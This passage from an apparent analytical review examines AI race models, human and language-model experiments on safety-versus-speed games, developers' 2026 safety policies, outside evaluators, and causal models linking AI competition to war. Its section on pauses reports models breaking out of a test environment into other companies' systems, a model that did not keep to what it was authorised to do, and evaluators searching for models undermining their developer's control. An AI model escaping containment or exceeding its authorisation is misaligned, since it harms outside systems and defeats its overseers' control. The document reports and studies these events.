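That last conclusion depends on measuring welfare as the developers' average payoff per round. This measure leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. If a developer's disaster did outsiders more than about 53 units of harm on the same scale, safety would be better even at p = 0.2. Averaging over rounds also favours speed. Two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones, but they reach it in 67 rounds instead of 100, so it adds more to their average. Two safe developers have a higher total payoff whenever p is at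 least 1 per cent. The model's case against regulation is therefore strongest when finishing early is valuable in itself, perhaps because developers can go straight on to another race.

Retaliation doesn't help in a short race. A developer that starts safe and then copies an unsafe rival falls behind in the first round and never catches up, because both then move at the same speed. Adding developers to each race makes matters worse here too, because it becomes more likely that at least one is unsafe and wins the prize. The range of conditions in which safety spreads without intervention also disappears.

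In a very long race, the income from each round and the chance of being caught both matter more than the prize. Suppose W is a million, p is 0.2, and a regulator has an even chance of detecting unsafe play in any round and wiping out that round's income. Safe play then spreads, although two unsafe developers would average 1.2 per round and two safe ones 1.0. In such cases, Han and colleagues find that less monitoring would raise welfare, again counting only the developers.

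Han and colleagues also model incentives, allowing safe developers to slow down unsafe rivals by giving up some of their own speed. If the penalty stops an unsafe developer completely, safe behaviour spreads throughout the zone where regulation is needed. But punishment can also suppress haste that would have been worthwhile. They find that rewarding safe developers with extra speed avoids this problem.

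### Sharing technology to prevent a race

Models based on imitation may not describe a contest between two governments well. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, object that evolutionary models leave out strategic choice and rely on selection to remove unsafe developers. Their own model, a preliminary draft, has two states that build up AI knowledge over time. A state that funds research may make a discovery, but it may also cause a failure that harms both states. Any discovery may be transformative AI, which brings a lasting benefit to the state that finds it first and a lasting loss to the other.

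The two states can avoid a race by making a pact. The follower stops doing research, and the leader gives it one older discovery for each new one it makes, which keeps the gap constant. If either side cheats, both race from then on. While the pact holds, the leader is sure to be first, the follower gets a growing stock of tested technology without having to develop it, and only the leader runs experiments that might fail.

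As the gap between the two states widens, the follower gives up less by not racing, but the leader has less reason to compensate it. In one worked case, a follower one discovery behind refuses the pact and a leader three or more ahead would break it, so the pact works only when the gap is two. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

The leader has an incentive to share only if ordinary discoveries bring moderate benefits. If the benefits are small, any sufficiently large gap prevents a race, because a distant follower either accepts a pact or drops out. If they are very large, no gap prevents one. The stakes also have to be high. When Stafford and Trager reduce the loser's cost in the worked case from 4 to 1 per period, the leader no longer fears a race enough to share anything. In the RAND game, by contrast, a larger first-mover advantage only makes countries more eager to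 accelerate.

Paying the follower in money is less reliable than giving it technology. The gap between leader and follower widens while the payments continue, until the leader can safely stop them, and a follower that foresees this will not agree. Giving the follower technology keeps it close enough to resume the race. Some pacts can survive even if the leader cannot see the follower's research, or the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries.

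The IAEA of the title is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recorded the agreement of states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, and promised those states access to civilian nuclear technology. Several of them could have built a bomb within a decade, so the nuclear powers had a reason to make concessions. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that one historian, Dane Swango, denies that the United States committed itself to such a trade, and that some studies find that states receiving civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons. The treaty is better evidence that rivals can make this kind of bargain than that the bargain works.

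These models differ on whether a large lead is safe. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a larger lead always makes the leader more careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a 2021 model by Stafford and others, a larger gap increases the risk when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* considers the follower's decision to use a risky technology. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not use the technology unless it catches up. None of the models includes an attack by the follower on the leader, which some theories of war predict when a lead becomes large.

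### If safety does not cost speed

Most of these results depend on an assumed trade-off between safety and competitiveness. In *Racing to the Precipice* and in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each unit of safety lowers a competitor's own score by one unit. Han and colleagues make safe developers slower and poorer. Roussel and colleagues make the advantage of racing proportional to the safety a country gives up. Stafford and Trager's model is the exception, because its states can reduce risk only by doing less research.

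To see the effect of this assumption, suppose that a unit of safety reduces a team's speed by k units instead of one. The derivation above then gives a leader's safety level of D/(ke), again with a maximum of 1. With D = 0.2 and e = 1, the level is 0.2 when k is 1, 0.4 when k is 0.5, and 1 when k is 0.2 or less. If safety does not reduce speed at all, every team chooses complete safety, whatever the level of enmity. Safety methods that slow teams less can therefore raise safety as much as lower enmity can. Halving either k or e doubles the leader's safety level until it reaches the maximum.

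Suppose that, in the model of Han and colleagues, UNSAFE saves the cost c but brings no extra speed. Two developers then always finish together, so with the earlier numbers a safe one averages 51 and an unsafe one 52(1 − p), whatever the rival does. Safety is better for any p above 2 per cent, and the conflict between private and common interest disappears. But a speed advantage of just 1 per cent brings the conflict back for p up to about 67 per cent, because the faster developer takes the whole prize, however small its lead. The trade-off between safety and speed would do less damage if luck also affected who won.

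Some precautions may even save time. Han and colleagues note that their model ignores the possibility that unsafe behaviour could lengthen the race if detected. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion on LessWrong, argues that a system needs some degree of safety to be effective. Suppose that an AI is useless below a safety level of 0.5, so no team goes lower. With D = 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety level then rises from 0.2 to 0.7, because the follower would have to drop below 0.5 to overtake it. A legal minimum that both teams had to obey would have the same effect, so a modest standard can make the winner considerably safer than the standard requires.

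Even when precautions cost a firm little, waiting can still put it at a disadvantage. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace, independent of their choices. The firms do not pay for that research, and the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of it. To be safe, a firm has to slow down until the research catches up. If the danger is low enough, it remains an equilibrium for both firms to develop at full speed, even when safety research advances almost as fast as they do. A company whose safety staff do not slow its engineers therefore still faces part of the trade-off between speed and safety, because it may have to delay a system that nobody yet knows how to make safe.

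## Testing race models on experiments and company conduct

Race models predict conduct that outsiders should be able to observe. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety level depends on its lead, which implies that developers would drop tests and shorten delays when rivals get close. If the game is a prisoner's dilemma, a developer would keep going while its rival pauses. A developer that expects this would refuse to promise a pause, or promise one only if others pause too.

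Race models would look weaker if safety effort rose and fell for reasons unrelated to rivals, if rivals did not exploit a pause, or if developers kept burdensome promises regardless of what others did.

Some restraint is compatible with a race model, however. A team that is far ahead may be cautious, and so may players in a coordination game who trust each other. A pause by a leading developer therefore counts against the prisoner's dilemma but not against every race model. Haste is ambiguous evidence too, because a company with no rivals would still want its revenue sooner. The best evidence would come from comparing similar developers, some with a rival close behind and some without. Nobody can arrange that comparison for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, but experimenters can put volunteers in a similar position.

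### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers. Some failed a comprehension test, ran out of time or lost their partner, which left 338 in the main analysis. Each played a company in a two-company race. In every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's choice, progress and accumulated risk.

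An unsafe move paid more than a safe one and moved a player faster, with the same numbers as in the earlier example from Han and colleagues. A safe move counted as one step. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

A winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A player who finished second faced no such risk.

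These rules give strong incentives. The table shows a player's expected earnings in a race of nine rounds, the average length. It also gives the share of Unsafe choices that people made and the share that the evolutionary model predicts at its standard settings. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) calculated the predicted share in *Humans Are More Diverse*.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Always unsafe, rival always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe choices, predicted | Unsafe choices, actual |
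|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 2% | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, recording them before they collected the data. They predicted that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but people were no more careful at the higher risk. They also predicted that people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six lotteries, would affect how often they played Unsafe, but it made no detectable difference.

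People played Unsafe somewhat more often in the 10 per cent condition, which was added later, as the table shows, although one caption in the paper has this reversed. The difference is barely significant at the usual threshold. It may also reflect the players' nationalities, since 69 per cent of those in that condition were South African, against 23 and 43 per cent in the other two. In regressions that control for nationality, age and sex, the level of risk has no significant effect.

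The evolutionary model fits the data better when its players imitate success only weakly and often act at random. But Fernández Domingos and Han chose the strength of imitation to fit the results, so the match is weak evidence for the model.

The data supported neither prediction. In an exploratory analysis, the clearest pattern was that players responded to their rival's last move. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In the preregistered type of analysis, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others, the ratio falls to about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance.

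The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead. The p-value for this effect is 0.048, 0.064 or 0.113 depending on the statistical model, and the usual threshold is 0.05. But among players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these patterns as cause and effect.

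The experiment also had no condition without a rival. Every pair competed under the same rules, and only the size of the risk varied, so the experiment can show how people behave in a race but not whether racing makes them less careful.

### Language models playing the same race

Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the game. They collected 60 sequences of choices from each model and compared the first five rounds with those of 340 of the human players.

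The models differed widely in how often they played Unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17 per cent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 33 per cent. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, came closest to the human rate of 56 per cent.

Players with similar averages can behave differently. Pham and colleagues ran a clustering program on all the sequences, and it found eleven groups of similar play. People's sequences appeared in all eleven. Every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into two groups, both of which begin with both players being safe. GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as people's, but about half of its sequences did not belong to any group.

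The rival's previous move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models, it was the level of risk.

In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last, which is consistent with a fear of falling behind. When the prompt described the company's executive as having a high tolerance for risk, the pattern reversed, to 63 per cent when leading and 50 per cent when last. Unsafe play also did not rise steadily with the number of companies, whereas in the formal models extra competitors usually increase the danger.

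It is doubtful that these choices reflect much strategy. Pham and colleagues tested whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent. Its choices also depended on labels. When P stood for Safe and Q for Unsafe, changing the story around the game changed its play, but when the letters were swapped, the story made no difference. Qwen was not one of the seven models compared, and larger models may understand the game better. Even so, a language model's choices in a game like this are poor evidence of what a person or a company would do.

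### From players to companies

In both experiments, the experimenters set the payoffs. Much of the disagreement about real developers is over their payoffs, including how much they lose from a month's delay, how likely an accident is, and who would bear the harm. A game can show what people do under given incentives, but applying the result to OpenAI or Google requires separate evidence that they face those incentives.

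An accident in the game hurts only the player who caused it, whereas a company's accident can harm outsiders, which gives the company less reason to be careful. But companies also have reputations, lawyers and time to think, which could make them more careful than anonymous players who had two minutes for each decision. The game also oddly makes the losing player immune from setbacks. As a result, at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player whose rival is always unsafe does better to fall behind on purpose and collect the income from each round than to tie for the prize.

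The tendency to respond in kind to a rival's last move is the result most likely to apply elsewhere, because it also often appears in experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas. If executives behave similarly, a careless release by one company makes one by a rival more likely, and visible caution could spread in the same way. The players' failure to distinguish between a 60 and a 90 per cent risk is harder to interpret. They saw the risk only as a number on a screen, and the computer decided whether a setback had occurred only after the race was over, so they had no chance to learn from a setback and slow down, an opportunity that frontier developers did have in 2026.

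### Safety policies that depend on rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The company made its caution depend on its lead, as the leader does in *Racing to the Precipice*, and this strongly supports race models.

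Other developers' policies depend on how careful their rivals are. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and must acknowledge the adjustment publicly. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework says the company's adoption of the protocols it describes may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

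Those two clauses fit the coordination game better than the prisoner's dilemma, in which a company would cut corners even if its rivals were careful. They also call for a different remedy than Anthropic's does. If a rival adopted strict safeguards, OpenAI would no longer have its reason to relax its own, but if that rival were close behind, Anthropic would still have its reason not to pause.

These clauses describe what a company might do, and they can serve other purposes, such as persuading governments that only a rule for everyone will work. They also may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August 2026.

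### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI began to slow model development after some of its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and entered other companies' systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

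The announcement attributes the pause to the July incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "critical" threshold for skill in cyberattacks. It doesn't make the pause conditional on what any other company does.

The slowdown was only partial. Smaller-scale training continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted, and the large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* (2026). Still, OpenAI says that the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that its monitoring system needs computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored models use, a rare figure for one part of the trade-off between safety and speed.

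OpenAI paused again in September, after a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. This pause covered reinforcement learning training and internal use of its most advanced models. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on 1 October.

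Outsiders had little chance to check this work. OpenAI described the restart in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before that publication, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

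Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The pause shows that the company would still stop some training after the February policy change, but not that it would stop development as a whole with a rival close behind.

OpenAI's most costly decision may have been to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up sales of the model while its competitors went on selling theirs. However, a model that exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, so concern for customers could have led to the same decision.

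These episodes are evidence against the simplest prisoner's dilemma, but they are a weaker test of *Racing to the Precipice*, because OpenAI may have been far enough ahead to keep its lead despite them. Two weeks in August and 11 days in September would matter much less to a company with a lead of several months than to one with a lead of several days. Outsiders can compare released models but can't see how far each company has got with its unreleased ones.

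It is also unclear whether rivals gained from OpenAI's pause. CNBC reporting reproduced in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) described new models in October as "rolling out faster than ever". The industry as a whole had therefore not visibly slowed, but this does not show that anyone sped up because OpenAI had stopped. Companies prepare releases long in advance, so a launch during the 11-day pause would be weak evidence of how a rival responded to it. To tell whether rivals exploited the pause, an analyst would need to know whether they moved staff, computing power or release dates after learning of it.

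### Matched pledges and the White House accord

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched a promise by Dario Amodei, his counterpart at Anthropic. In an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei had argued for slower development of advanced models and proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei called this the key step for making any commitment on pace verifiable, and committed Anthropic to it "unilaterally" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*).

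Anthropic had begun to carry out its promise by 15 October. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, received company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

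CNA also reports that before these terms were agreed, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. It says Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Anthropic's arrangements with other evaluators are narrower. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, for example, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

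OpenAI did not announce its own programme until 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and it offered less. It chose four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for attempts by models to undermine OpenAI's control over them. The team may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

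Several researchers complained that the assessors did not have the access an employee would have. They told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to staff and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

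A dispute over dismissals had already raised doubts about how freely OpenAI staff could talk to outsiders. In October, the company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva, two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

The voluntary White House accord of 29 September, which Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed, committed the companies to less than Altman had promised. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Those terms concern oversight, not the speed of development. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the relevant promise as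 working with independent external auditors or evaluators, which a limited programme could do.

When OpenAI announced its assessors, it cited the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord but falls short of Altman's pledge, and reads the company's silence about the pledge as a retreat. If he is right, the accord gave OpenAI an easier standard to meet than the pledge it had made in reply to a competitor.

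The pledges nevertheless fit poorly with a strict prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic acted without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI responded by promising the same, much as a player in the human experiment might answer a safe move with a safe move. But cooperation was easy in this case, because admitting evaluators need not delay a model, though it takes some staff time and risks embarrassment and leaks. A unilateral promise to train more slowly would have been a much harder test, and neither company made one.

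Evaluators could matter more later, because a threat to resume racing works only if each side can detect the other's cheating. METR's assessments at OpenAI will focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A competitor might trust METR more than OpenAI to confirm that such a run had stopped. Gyges doubts that METR could fill this role even at Anthropic, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. A rival deciding whether to slow down would have the same reasons to doubt METR.

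### Other explanations for restraint

Incidents best explain the timing of OpenAI's pauses. Both pauses followed a security failure, and OpenAI gives the July incident as a reason for the first. Anthropic changed its policy in February, before that summer's incidents, when competition was already intense. This sequence suggests that competition led developers to loosen their commitments while the danger was still largely hypothetical, and that they became more cautious once something had gone wrong. This conclusion is tentative because there are so few cases.

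A company's reaction to an incident can be consistent with a race model, because the incident can change the payoffs. If a company discovers that its models can escape, it may raise its estimate of the shared harm from acceleration, and in the RAND game that can be enough to end the prisoner's dilemma. The pauses would then show that danger matters to developers, without showing that they disregard their rivals.

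These dangers also threatened the companies themselves. A model that can break out of a training environment may damage its developer's own systems, and the developer is accountable to anyone else who is harmed. Race models imply that companies will neglect safety most where the harm falls on other people. A long pause over a danger that mostly threatened outsiders would therefore be stronger evidence against race models than a pause to repair a company's own security.

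Liability probably added to the pressure, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the incidents that led to it. California sued OpenAI in November, three months after the first pause, so the lawsuit could have influenced the decision to pause only if the company expected it. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general alleges OpenAI has a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Proving this would show that the company traded safety for speed, but not that it did so because of competitors.

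Reputation may explain the public pledges better than it explains the engineering work. Mother Jones describes falling public approval of OpenAI's technology, and Amodei wrote his essay after researchers had left Anthropic and voiced fears about the technology. A company worried about its image has good reason to announce that it will admit evaluators, and its competitors have good reason not to look worse. Companies would then compete to appear safer, and a race model could represent this by adding a reward for visible caution to the safe developer's payoff. The reward would encourage only the precautions that outsiders can see, unless evaluators also reported on the rest.

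ITPro says that political pressure forced OpenAI's decision on the assessors, whereas Mowshowitz says that nobody was forcing the company to do anything. Trump had praised the companies' "self-policing" and signalled that he would let it continue, so the immediate threat of federal rules was weak. Companies could still have hoped that voluntary measures would keep federal rules away. That hope would explain why they preferred outside evaluators, whom, according to CNA, they were presenting as a safeguard that would not slow development. It explains less well why OpenAI interrupted its own training in August, six weeks before the accord.

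## Building a causal model from AI competition to war

A model of war has to follow the effects of a race further than race models usually do. To build one, an analyst names the outcome, maps the causal links that lead to it, defines each mediator in measurable terms, and states what evidence would count against each link.

### The outcome, the cause and the arrows

"Conflict" could mean anything from a cyberattack to a nuclear exchange, so the outcome should be an event that observers could agree had happened. One candidate is a war between the United States and China that begins within ten years and kills at least 1,000 soldiers. The period matters because a 1 per cent chance of war each year amounts to a nearly 10 per cent chance over a decade.

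The effect of racing on the chance of war depends on what racing is compared with. Racing might raise that chance a great deal compared with a treaty that halts the training of advanced models, but very little compared with ordinary commercial development. Here, racing means that both governments speed up their AI programmes to beat each other, and the alternative is that both keep to their existing plans.

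In the model with two mediators, racing has arrows to perceived threat and to concentration of power between states, and each of these has an arrow to war. Concentration of power also has an arrow to perceived threat, because a state's idea of the harm a rival could do depends partly on how strong the rival is. A direct arrow from racing to war covers everything else, such as an accident with a hastily deployed weapon. Leaving out an arrow is also a claim, because a missing arrow in a causal graph means that one variable has no direct effect on the other, as *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) explains.

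Concentration of power within a state, for instance in a leader who no longer needs the cooperation of a large army, could also affect the chance of war. This is a separate variable and would need its own arrows in the model.

No published model appears to use exactly these two mediators, so the pair combines ideas from separate works. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes the closest argument, though without equations. It argues that a race would make war more likely by encouraging states to automate nuclear decisions, by making the balance of power harder to judge, and by raising fears that the balance was shifting. The last of these links the two mediators, since the prospect of a shift in power causes the fear. The paper adds that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack. An analyst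 therefore has to measure perceived threat separately from the actual distribution of power.

Other writers relate power and perceived threat differently. In one scenario in *Great Power Conflict*, a forum post, hostility and fear are already high, and a state attacks because it expects its rival to become much stronger soon. Fear in this scenario is a background condition that makes a shift in power dangerous. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* assumes that access to AI capabilities overwhelmingly determines geopolitical outcomes. If that is right, perceived threat adds little, and an analyst could model power alone.

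The table suggests measures for each link and evidence that would count against it.

| Link | What to measure | Evidence against the link |
|---|---|---|
| Racing → perceived threat | Officials' private estimates of the chance that the rival will attack | The estimates stay the same after the rival announces a large AI programme |
| Racing → concentration of power between states | The ratio of the two states' computing power, or how many months one state's best models trail the other's | Followers copy advances so quickly that the gap does not widen |
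| Concentration of power between states → perceived threat | Both of the above | Officials in the weaker state are no more worried when the gap widens |
| Perceived threat → war | The estimates above, and later wars | Frightened governments go to war no more often than calm ones, perhaps because deterrence works |
| Concentration of power between states → war | The gap above, and later wars | States that fall behind give way instead of attacking |

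Perceived threat is hard to measure because governments keep their estimates of a rival's intentions secret. Speeches are a poor substitute because officials may exaggerate a threat to win funding. Military spending on AI is an even worse substitute because it is part of racing. An analyst who used it to measure perceived threat would find a strong link between threat and racing because both measures would capture racing.

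### Direct and indirect effects

Let A be 1 if the states race and 0 if they do not, let M be the level of perceived threat, and let Y be 1 if war follows and 0 if not. Y(a, m) is the outcome if A is set to a and M to m, and M(a) is the level of threat that a would produce. E stands for the average, which for Y is simply the probability of war. Averaging the definitions in *Testing High-Dimensional Mediation Effect with Arbitrary Exposure-Mediator Coefficients* (2023) gives:

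Total effect = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

Natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

Natural indirect effect = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

The direct effect is the effect of racing when threat stays at the level it would have had without racing. The indirect effect is the effect of the change in threat when the states race in both cases. Adding the two effects cancels the term E[Y(1, M(0))] and leaves the total effect. Nobody can observe the world this term describes, in which two states race but fear each other only as much as they would have without racing.

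*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets out the computer scientist Judea Pearl's mediation formula, which expresses these quantities in terms of probabilities that an analyst could in principle estimate. If threat has only two levels, high and low, the indirect effect is the rise in the chance of high threat multiplied by the extra chance of war that high threat brings.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose racing raises the chance of high perceived threat from 0.3 to 0.6, and the chance of war is 0.04 under high threat and 0.01 otherwise. Without racing, the chance of war is 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.019. With racing, it is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.028. Racing therefore adds 0.9 percentage points, all of it through perceived threat. The shortcut of multiplying the two differences gives the same answer, 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.009.

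Now suppose that racing is also dangerous in itself, and more so when threat is high:

| Chance of war | Low threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|
| **No racing** | 1% | 4% |
| **Racing** | 2% | 6% |

The chance of war with racing is now 4.4 per cent, so the total effect is 2.5 percentage points. If racing occurred but threat stayed at its no-racing level, the chance would be 3.2 per cent. The direct effect is therefore 1.3 points and the indirect effect is 1.2 points.

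The total effect can be divided in more than one way, as *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models* (2019) points out. An analyst could instead measure the indirect effect with the no-racing row, where high threat adds only 3 points. This gives an indirect effect of 0.9 points and a direct effect of 1.6. Threat accounts for 48 per cent of the total by the first method and 36 per cent by the second, so anyone who claims that some share of the danger "runs through" threat should say which method they used.

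The controlled direct effect, which is the effect of racing with threat held fixed, may be more useful to a policymaker than either share. Racing would still add 1 point if inspections kept threat low, and 2 points if threat were high whatever anyone did.

### Counting a path twice

Adding the second mediator makes it easy to count the same danger twice. In the simpler figures, high threat adds 3 points to the chance of war. Suppose racing also raises the chance from 0.2 to 0.5 that one state gains a large lead. A large lead directly adds 1 point to the chance of war, and it raises the chance of high threat by 0.5. Half of the total 0.3 rise in the chance of high threat (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15) then comes from the greater chance of a lead, and half has other causes.

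| Path | Points added to the chance of war |
|---|---|
| Racing → threat → war | 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 |
| Racing → lead → threat → war | 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 |
| Racing → lead → war | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |
| **Total** | **1.2** |

An analyst who studies threat will attribute 0.9 points to it, and one who studies power will attribute 0.75 points to the lead. Both are right, but adding their results gives 1.65 points, which is over a third too high because both figures include the middle path.

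The overlap causes no problem when estimating what a single policy would achieve. Keeping threat from rising would prevent 0.9 points, and keeping the lead from widening would prevent 0.75. Doing both would prevent 1.2.

### Two models of escalation from smaller wars

Kempkey and colleagues express the stages from a smaller war, such as a civil or proxy war, to a great-power war as a product, which they call Model A:

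smaller wars × great-power involvement × escalation × (1 − de-escalation)

The first factor is the frequency of smaller wars that could plausibly attract great powers. The next is the chance that great powers join on opposing sides, for example by sending arms or advisers. Escalation is the chance that this leads to a direct confrontation between them, and de-escalation is the chance that diplomacy or restraint stops it. The paper calls the product the probability of great-power war given a smaller war, but because the first factor is a frequency, the product is closer to the expected number of great-power wars in a given period.

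Model B describes how smaller wars could worsen relations in general:

instability effect × great-power crises × chance that a crisis becomes a war

The instability effect is a multiplier, and a value of 1 means smaller wars make no difference. Suppose great powers have a crisis every five years on average and 2 per cent of crises lead to war. The risk is then 0.4 per cent a year, and a multiplier of 1.25 raises it to 0.5 per cent. Many small wars could matter in Model B even if none was likely to escalate by itself. Managing particular disputes reduces the risk in Model A, but reducing it in Model B may require arms control or better management of alliances.

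The five recurring intermediate variables enter both models:

| Variable | Where it enters Model A | Where it enters Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of information | De-escalation | Instability effect |
| Time available for decisions | Escalation | Chance that a crisis becomes a war |
| Great powers' perception of threat | Involvement | Instability effect |
| Spread of military capabilities | Frequency of smaller wars | Instability effect |
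| Erosion of norms | Involvement and escalation | Instability effect |

Kempkey and colleagues recommend studying these variables first, because a policy that improved one of them could reduce several risks at once. They also warn that, because they analyze the pathways separately, they overstate the total risk by double counting where pathways share a cause, such as the spread of AI capabilities, and understate it where pathways reinforce each other. They do not estimate which error is larger.

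AI competition is an intermediate step in one of Kempkey and colleagues' pathways. Smaller wars serve as testing grounds for AI weapons, and successful demonstrations push rivals to build their own. In Ukraine, a machine-vision system flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Kempkey and colleagues consider it close to certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. They consider it an open question whether this makes great-power war more likely, partly because cheap drones in Ukraine seem to have helped defenders. AI competition is a mediator in their model and the cause in the model with two mediators, so the two models could be joined in sequence.

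As AI advances, they judge that great-power involvement and escalation through proxy wars are both likely to increase, and that de-escalation is somewhat likely to get worse. When a model multiplies its factors, the direction of each change does not always determine whether the overall risk rises or falls. They note that states may get involved more often but escalate less when they can disown their proxies. If involvement rose by half and escalation fell by half, the risk of great-power war would fall by a quarter.

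The Cold War is a difficult case for Model A because none of its dozens of proxy conflicts led to direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to successful de-escalation rather than a lack of danger. They cite 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984, and a study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed to defending an ally. In 41.4 per cent of those cases, the commitment failed to stop the adversary from escalating.

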